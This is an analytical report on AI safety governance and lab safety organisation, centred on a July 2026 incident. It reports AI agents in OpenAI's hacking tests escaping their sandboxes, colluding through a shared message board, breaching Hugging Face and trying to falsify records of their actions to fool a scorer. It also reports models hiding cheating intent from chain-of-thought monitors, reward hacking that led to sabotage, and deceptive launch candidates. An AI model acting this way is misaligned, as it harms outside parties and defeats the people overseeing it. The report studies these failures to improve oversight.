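Older industries have methods for finding risks that aren't already on a list. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each thing a system is supposed to do and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". If a chatbot is supposed to be encouraging, a team applying "more" would ask what happens when it encourages people too much. The team could have identified sycophancy this way without having read a paper about it. Such a study is a written procedure that an auditor can check, so a compliance process can include a search for unlisted risks. But engineers developed these methods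 for systems with clear boundaries and fairly predictable behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem to adapt them to general-purpose AI, where risks can arise from complicated interactions.

They also object to how developers judge the risks on their lists. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, and some consider only how much a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. If every release adds a little risk and each company compares itself with its rivals, all the models can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

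The paper surveys problems and deliberately proposes no solutions. It shows where the frameworks have gaps. It does not measure how much time any company spends on unlisted risks, so it does not show that following a framework leaves staff with less time to look for those risks.

### What an auditor should check

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. The company may not tie payment to the result. These protections are useful, but the auditor's job is to check compliance, much as it is under the Digital Services Act. An auditor who noticed that the company's framework ignored a serious danger would have no clear duty to report it if it fell outside the legal definition.

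Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed something more ambitious. Their audits would cover four broad areas:

- deliberate misuse;
- unintended behaviour by the model;
- the security of models and user data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or the encouragement of self-harm.

The last area would have covered much of what went wrong with ChatGPT in 2025. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. They could choose their own measures rather than accept the company's, and widen an audit when something unexpected came up. They would mark their conclusions as out of date when the facts behind them changed.

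The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers; it requires more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company says. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues worried that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and recommended a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States.

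Even these auditors would spend most of their time checking a company against its own promises, the law and accepted practice. Their freedom to change the scope would let them notice something new, but it would also make their work more expensive and harder to compare between companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in demand for these services. They also know from experience how little access outsiders usually get.

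### Why a short list may still be worth having

A prosecutor can much more easily prove that a company skipped a promised test than that it didn't think hard enough about dangers nobody had named. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer's published framework is legally binding in California, and that each failure to follow it can cost up to $1 million. In Illinois, a repeated violation can cost $3 million. These fines are small for companies this large, but a public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could do more damage than the fine.

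A list also protects the budget for the tests it requires, as supporters of mandates argue. A safety team would have much less to point to in an argument with the product team under a vague duty to consider all possible harms. The EU code also requires senior managers to make sure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power, and it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough companies adopt it.

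But in California this protection doesn't extend to open-ended research. Binding frameworks may also make companies more careful about what they promise. In 2023, OpenAI could commit to searching for "unknown unknowns" without legal risk. A lawyer reviewing the same commitment today might ask how the company would prove it had kept its word, and suggest leaving the commitment out.

Enforcement may be weak even for listed risks. A committee of the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

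The whistleblower rules also depend on the list. SB 53 gives safety staff special protection when they report either a breach of the law or a serious danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An engineer who had seen a model evade its controls could use the anonymous channel that large developers must provide, and would get monthly updates on the investigation. She would have no such right under SB 53 if she thought a chatbot was leaving lonely users worse off, unless her employer had also broken the law or misled the public about its compliance.

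## Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind place and fund safety work

California's law requires large AI developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but each company decides who does the safety work and whom they report to. If the companies were turning safety into a compliance function, safety staff would increasingly report to lawyers or a chief compliance officer and spend more of their time on mandatory tests and reports. OpenAI has mostly moved its safety teams into its research organisation instead. Its lawyers have also gained influence, but mainly over the documents it writes for regulators.

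### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI once had a trust and safety division much like a social media company's. Its head, Dave Willner, left in July 2023, and by the end of that year three teams had taken its place:

- Safety Systems worked on the misuse of existing products such as ChatGPT.
- Preparedness assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's newest and forthcoming models.
- Superalignment looked for ways to control a future AI more capable than all of humanity.

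Superalignment was purely a research team, so the change made discovery research more prominent. The arrangement did not last, as TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and later reports describe.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave, and OpenAI dissolves the team |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI closes his AGI Readiness team |
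| April 2025 | The head of Preparedness takes another job at the company, and OpenAI describes the work as spread across several teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and hires a new head of Preparedness from Anthropic |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, leaves |
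| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, and OpenAI denies it |

The closed teams did different jobs. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work. When Brundage left, he wrote that no leading laboratory was ready, and he gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given its leader, Joshua Achiam, a broad brief that included the company's culture. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weaker evidence of a retreat from technical research than Superalignment's.

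The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about wording. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams each taking one subject. Both sides also agree that the work continues. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, now studies what would happen if AI systems began improving themselves.

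OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams once before, in 2025, and hired a new head ten months later. So an organisation chart may be a poor guide to what staff do from day to day. But the change could matter for unfamiliar risks, because with separate leaders for biology and cybersecurity, a danger that falls between the two may be nobody's responsibility unless Jain or her colleagues look for it. Companies adopted enterprise risk management to catch dangers of this kind.

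TNW also gives the case for splitting up such a team. A central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and it may sit far from the people building the models. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner. OpenAI's new structure gives these specialists the closeness to the business that risk staff had at the more successful banks in 2007, but how much independence they keep is less clear.

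### Towards compliance, or towards research and product?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He was arguing against making safety a final checkpoint, as compliance departments often do. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. Neither side described the merger as a move towards compliance.

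OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and TNW reports that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI described the changes to Preparedness as streamlining. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in the same period, as did Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the internal committee that advises on the safety of launches. However, the sales chief and a former chief operating officer also left, so the departures are weak evidence that OpenAI singled out safety. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

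The clearest sign of a growing compliance function at OpenAI is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU code. The legal department decides which changes to the framework are necessary and oversees them. OpenAI also promised continuing "legal and compliance reviews" to check that its risk managers follow the framework. Important changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for the company's models in the EU.

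OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On paper, this resembles what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended for one employee with two tasks, because different people now handle the measurable and less measurable duties. But only the legal document carries fines and fixed deadlines. If money ran short, a manager could more easily cut work under the Preparedness Framework that the law did not also require.

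OpenAI must also cover harmful manipulation in the legal document, although its own framework no longer does. It admitted that it was "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess the risk. Having to cover it gives staff a reason to develop a method, although the company also wrote that monitoring after release may suit many of these dangers better than testing beforehand.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work

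Anthropic separates the search for new failures from enforcing its usage policy. Its Alignment team studies how models come to misbehave, and its Interpretability team studies the computations inside them. Its Frontier Red Team investigates dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. The Safeguards team enforces the usage policy but also looks for new kinds of misuse.

Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved decisions to train or release models, made sure the policy had enough resources and told the board about breaches. These duties resemble a compliance officer's, though in October 2024 the company had given the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A scientist is well placed to understand a strange new result, but a chief scientist helps to build the models he is judging,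 so he lacks the independence expected of a bank's compliance staff.

Google DeepMind combines some of this work in one team. In August 2024 the leaders of its AGI Safety and Alignment team said that one part researched topics like interpretability and supervising very capable AI, while another developed the company's safety framework and ran its tests. A separate group trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. Google, the parent company, does much of the enforcement, and its threat-intelligence staff investigate hackers who use Gemini. Under the 2025 framework, councils of senior staff review the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability level.

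| Company | Discovery research | Enforcement of usage rules | Oversight of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research and safety teams under one vice-president | Safety staff and investigators of misuse | Safety Advisory Group and a board committee; lawyers for the regulatory document |
| Anthropic | Alignment, Interpretability and Frontier Red Team | Safeguards | Responsible Scaling Officer and the board |
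| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Largely Google | Councils at Google DeepMind and Google |

None of the three laboratories puts the people who look for new failures in a compliance department, so the premise that they run safety as a compliance function is mostly wrong, at least as a description of reporting lines. A research team can still spend its time on mandatory tests. This would be hard to see from outside at Google DeepMind, where the same team runs those tests and looks for new failures.

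### What the researchers found

All three research groups have found failures that no existing checklist included. In March 2025 OpenAI published experiments with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second model read this reasoning and detected plans to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When the researchers penalised the first model during training for reasoning that revealed such plans, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.

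This result shows how managing safety by metrics can mislead. A department that counted suspicious passages of reasoning would have seen the count fall and concluded that the model had improved, much as BP's managers were reassured by a low injury rate at Texas City.

Anthropic found another route to misalignment in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where the cheating worked. The model also began to deceive people in unrelated situations. When they asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Developers had long regarded cheating on programming tests as a nuisance that produced bad code.

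In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions, the model stopped repeating the word and began to reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. Within days of the attack's publication, ChatGPT began warning users that asking it to repeat a word forever might break its rules. The discovery had become something to enforce, but the warning did not remove the memorised text from the model.

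The two results from 2025 appeared after the companies had adopted safety frameworks, so the frameworks did not end discovery research. But a few successes can't show whether there would have been more without the frameworks.

### Staff and computing power

Superalignment is the only one of these teams to which a company publicly promised a specific share of its computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed and the company was growing fast, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total over time. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its total every year, it would have 800 units by 2026, and the promised 20 would be 2.5% of them.

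Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is good evidence that discovery research lost out on resources, but Leike said it lost out to products, and none of these accounts mentions compliance work.

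The best-known staff count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from roughly 30 to about 16 within months. He thought most of those who left had individually given up as the company turned towards products. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered fit to publish.

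His number is one former employee's estimate and covers only one kind of safety work. Others at OpenAI worked on the safety of existing models, and some of Superalignment's members had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI said it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the fear of AGI overblown, so they might not have regarded a smaller team as a loss. Lobbyists' influence over publications can keep even a well-staffed team's findings from outsiders. Meta faced a similar complaint, that its lawyers restricted research on children in virtual reality.

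The leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far in 2024, making it about 1.9 times as large. Without a starting number or comparable figures for the rest of the company, outsiders can't tell whether the team's share of staff rose.

OpenAI has also funded safety work outside its permanent teams. In April 2026 it launched a fellowship for external researchers to do independent safety and alignment research at the company. A fellowship may protect unusual projects from the demands of the next launch. But it can also be small and temporary, and the number of fellows would not show whether permanent researchers had more or less time for such projects.

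None of the three companies publishes how much staff, money and computing power it gives to discovery research, policy enforcement and framework compliance, or how those amounts have changed since the new laws took effect. These figures would show most directly whether compliance crowds out the search for new risks. A company could release them in broad bands, such as the percentage of safety staff who spend most of their time on work the law requires, without revealing much to competitors.

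### What company researchers publish

Published papers are the nearest public substitute for budgets. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. To avoid double counting, it divides credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

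They found that company research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them, both before a product's release. Research on bias and other problems in everyday use had received less attention. They also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects they considered high-stakes, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) touched on at least one of these, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). Both totals count all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety.

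The companies had published about six papers on behavioural subjects such as sycophancy and persuasion, and no paper in the sample studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The count ended a month before OpenAI released the update that made its chatbot sycophantic. The researchers also found only four papers on moderation and filtering, from companies and universities together, so the published research shows little sign that enforcement was taking over the companies' safety work.

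Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk, so their evidence fits the view that exotic dangers distract from present harms better than the view that compliance displaces the discovery of new risks. Their argument about testing does bear on compliance. Test questions need labels in advance, so most tests measure what researchers already know how to measure and reveal little about unknown weaknesses. By that reasoning, a company could test extensively and still neglect unfamiliar risks.

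The "before release" category is too broad to settle the matter, because it includes both routine safety tests and OpenAI's experiment with hidden cheating, which was a discovery. Strauss and colleagues also used a language model to help classify the papers, and they left out the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Companies may also study users without publishing the results. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues noted reports that it was holding papers back for competitive reasons.

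In an earlier count, in 2024, Oscar Delaney and colleagues examined 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found few or none in three areas where they also expected companies to have little incentive to do more: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, the safety of several AI systems acting together, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Anthropic has since done a good deal of work on deliberately misaligned models, so weak incentives did not prevent that research. The safety of interacting systems became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents worked together in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

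### David Robinson and trial and error

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned after three and a half years. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Under this method, which the company calls iterative deployment, it releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

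He wrote that his colleagues were clever, hard-working and trying to make good choices, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), but he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Although his own job was to document safety checks, he took the view that competition and leadership decide how safe a company is.

OpenAI had already argued for its method in a passage that the blogger thezvi quoted at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated early systems with great caution. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual release gives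 society time to adapt.

The disagreement is over whether early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to learn from. OpenAI's flattering update partly supports the company's view, since OpenAI quickly reversed the mistake and it led to better tests. Robinson worries about systems that can do serious damage before anyone withdraws them. He asked readers to imagine autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals' computers, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

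His models were the nuclear power plant and the busy airport, where several layers of protection stand between a human mistake and a disaster. Such layers protect much better if their failures are independent. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If some shared weakness also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, the joint failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Two monitors built from the same AI model could easily share a weakness, which would be an unfamiliar risk if nobody had thought of it.

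Strict safeguards of this kind therefore depend on discovery research. According to the essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, engineers in such fields must understand what a device should do in every situation that matters, which conditions it will face, and how its parts produce its behaviour. They then compare their predictions with simulations and physical tests. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Robinson himself called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI, and he did not think new rules and laws would be enough.

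Both of his model industries, nuclear power and aviation, also have formal ways of learning about unexpected problems. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that year to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from faults and near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. An AI company that copied these industries' checklists but not their reporting would miss a valuable way to learn about such problems. Trial and error is dangerous, but it is also one way AI companies find risks nobody had listed. A company that gives it up needs another way to find them, such as long, open-ended tests before release.

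OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. In August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and begun to rewrite its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These steps were substantial, but they also fit Robinson's description of a company that improves its safeguards after something has gone wrong.

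### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. That decision fits Robinson's description less well. Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

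After the flattering update, OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could block a launch, and it kept that promise for an important product. This suggests that a strict launch gate can protect the public when managers respect it. OpenAI's safety staff reported to a research executive at the time, so that reporting line does not rule out a firm refusal to launch.

This example supports using rules, but it also supports the research that came before them. Before anyone could enforce a standard, someone had to recognise deception as a problem, work out how to measure it and persuade managers to take the result seriously. Enforcing the standard then required little discovery. OpenAI may also have had other motives. Regulators and journalists were watching it closely after the July intrusion, and a deceptive new model could have embarrassed the company as it prepared to sell shares.

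Even a strict launch gate applies only when a model is about to reach customers, and a company may run the model internally for months before then. Jain acknowledged this when she said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. The models involved in the July intrusion were still under evaluation, so a rule about what OpenAI may sell would not have stopped them.

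## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. OpenAI employees had seen warning signs in the six weeks before the break-in, and the company later published an account, with dates, of what they noticed and what they did.

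### What the agents did

In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) must find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and did not intend the agents to have internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied them with software, and some began leaving notes for one another there, turning it into an improvised message board. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a problem, the more likely they were to join the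 board.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to others. About 700 took part in the attack.

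The agents had quickly found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the agents' methods, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that only a few employees used, according to CyberScoop, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. Some agents refused to take part,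 and one described the project in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

The research model's training had probably encouraged this behaviour. When a tool was missing or broken, agents sometimes completed the task by tampering with the systems around them, and OpenAI's scoring rewarded them for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

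### The warning signs

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
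| 5 July | The software service had failed the night before, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

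Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. When responders investigated the alert of 19 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part the next day.

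### Why the warnings went no further

OpenAI wrote that neither the message board nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. But one team had seen the board in May, and the responders on 27 June had traced their alert to it. OpenAI did not identify the May team, say whom that team told, or explain the on-call staff's advice in June. Those staff may have thought the activity was normal, since agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software.

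The response on 5 July was competent by the usual standards of a security team. Staff closed the route the intruder had used and reported the flaw to the service's developer, JFrog, the next day. But they treated the problem as faulty software. Someone who saw the agents as the problem would also have asked why the agents were cooperating and whether they would look for another way out once the tests resumed.

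OpenAI later acknowledged that new kinds of agent behaviour may not fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". This is the best evidence in the case that familiar categories can hide an unfamiliar risk. The responders followed their standard procedure for a compromised server, but it did not cover cooperation among agents. However, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that regulatory work kept anyone too busy to investigate.

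Only OpenAI has given an account of who knew what. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts, but their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" instead of "could" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, so more of the internal record may come out.

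### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI sells its models with several safeguards, none of which protected the ExploitGym tests. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, and standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review risky actions before the first one carries them out.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every hacking task. But a monitor that watches an agent and alerts a person needn't lower the agent's score, so wanting an accurate test doesn't explain why there was no such monitor.

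OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses AI to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with its actions. Before the incident, the company applied it to many of its most advanced training runs and to most internal use of coding agents, but not to these tests. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate experiment, it gave models the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

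The estimate of more than a day is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had studied the incident and improved the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour before testing it. A fairer test would use the version that existed in early July. The agents had also tried to falsify records of their own actions to fool the scorer, although OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors read. An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had not acted on one on 27 June.

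### Three explanations

One explanation is that OpenAI protected the systems that outsiders could hold it responsible for and left its internal work exposed. European law gives this some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. California's legislators also weakened SB 53's rules on internal use before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they dropped a requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, so the state now receives only confidential summaries. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

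But SB 53 does cover internal use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's framework must address how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The text of the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires a company reporting an incident to state whether it involved internal use. Further evidence against this explanation is that OpenAI closely monitored its employees' coding agents, which no customer saw. The company may have expected most of the danger to come from people misusing its products, as it had when it designed its safety tests for the flattering ChatGPT update.

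OpenAI's findings about the missing safeguards suggest a different explanation, that the company could have prevented the intrusion by applying its ordinary controls everywhere, without discovering anything new. Researchers had known for about a decade that AI systems cheat to earn rewards. In April 2026 Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model got out of a sandbox after researchers told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The cooperation between agents was newer, and OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. But a monitor could have flagged an agent for leaving its sandbox even if nobody had imagined a message board.

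However, the monitor came from discovery research and builds on work like OpenAI's March 2025 experiments on detecting when models plan to cheat. A company that had funded only enforcement would have had no such monitor to extend to its tests.

The remaining explanation, poor escalation, best accounts for the weeks before the attack. Three times, staff using their existing tools noticed something wrong. A manager who knew about all three incidents and had the power to stop the tests would probably not have restarted them two days after the third. OpenAI had failed in a similar way in 2025, when it released the flattering update despite testers' doubts. The company reorganised its safety teams in July, too late to explain the decisions of May and June. OpenAI has not said whether a deadline influenced the decision to resume testing, so the role of commercial pressure is unclear.

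OpenAI remained unaware of the attack from 11 to 19 July because monitors were missing. Poor escalation can't explain this part of the failure, since nobody at the company had anything to pass on. The two problems also made each other worse. Better monitoring would have shown staff how far the agents had gone, and clearer authority would have allowed someone to act on the little that staff did see.

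### Paused training and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 19 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In late August some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause cost OpenAI money and delayed its research, which is some evidence that managers took the problem seriously once it was public.

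OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the rule covers any use with tools. The company is also rewriting its plan for safety incidents to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

The most serious alerts now page a responder at any hour. Responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which reverses the shift that Barkett and colleagues described.

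On 19 July, the security alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If someone had received the alert at once and followed the new rule, the pause would have come at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

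The rule could also be hard to keep. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day and raises a false severe alert on one in 10,000. Responders would get ten false alerts a day and spend five hours on them if each took the full half-hour. They might dismiss alerts too quickly or ask for a higher threshold. OpenAI is building tools to stop a run automatically if nobody answers, but these wouldn't help if someone answers and wrongly decides that the alert is harmless.

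Some of the changes address causes as well as detection. OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It also promised audits to find kinds of misalignment that its existing tests miss. Unauthorised cooperation between agents is now a listed risk in OpenAI's escalation rules. The audits will have to find risks that are not yet listed, but OpenAI did not say how many people or how much computing power they would get.

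### What Anthropic, Meta and Google found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations the company had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

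| Company | How its models reached the internet | Whose systems they entered | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of a closed environment | Hugging Face, two other outside services' users, and OpenAI itself | 21 July |
| Anthropic | An outside tester's environment had a connection open by mistake | Three organisations | 30 July |
| Meta | Same kind of mistake, same tester | One unnamed company | 5 August |
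| Google | A badly configured test by the same tester | Three companies | September |

Anthropic had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, run by a security firm called Irregular, was connected, so they did not need to break out. As at OpenAI, the usual customer safeguards were off. The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. As Anthropic acknowledged, three incidents under different conditions are too few to show that newer models are safer.

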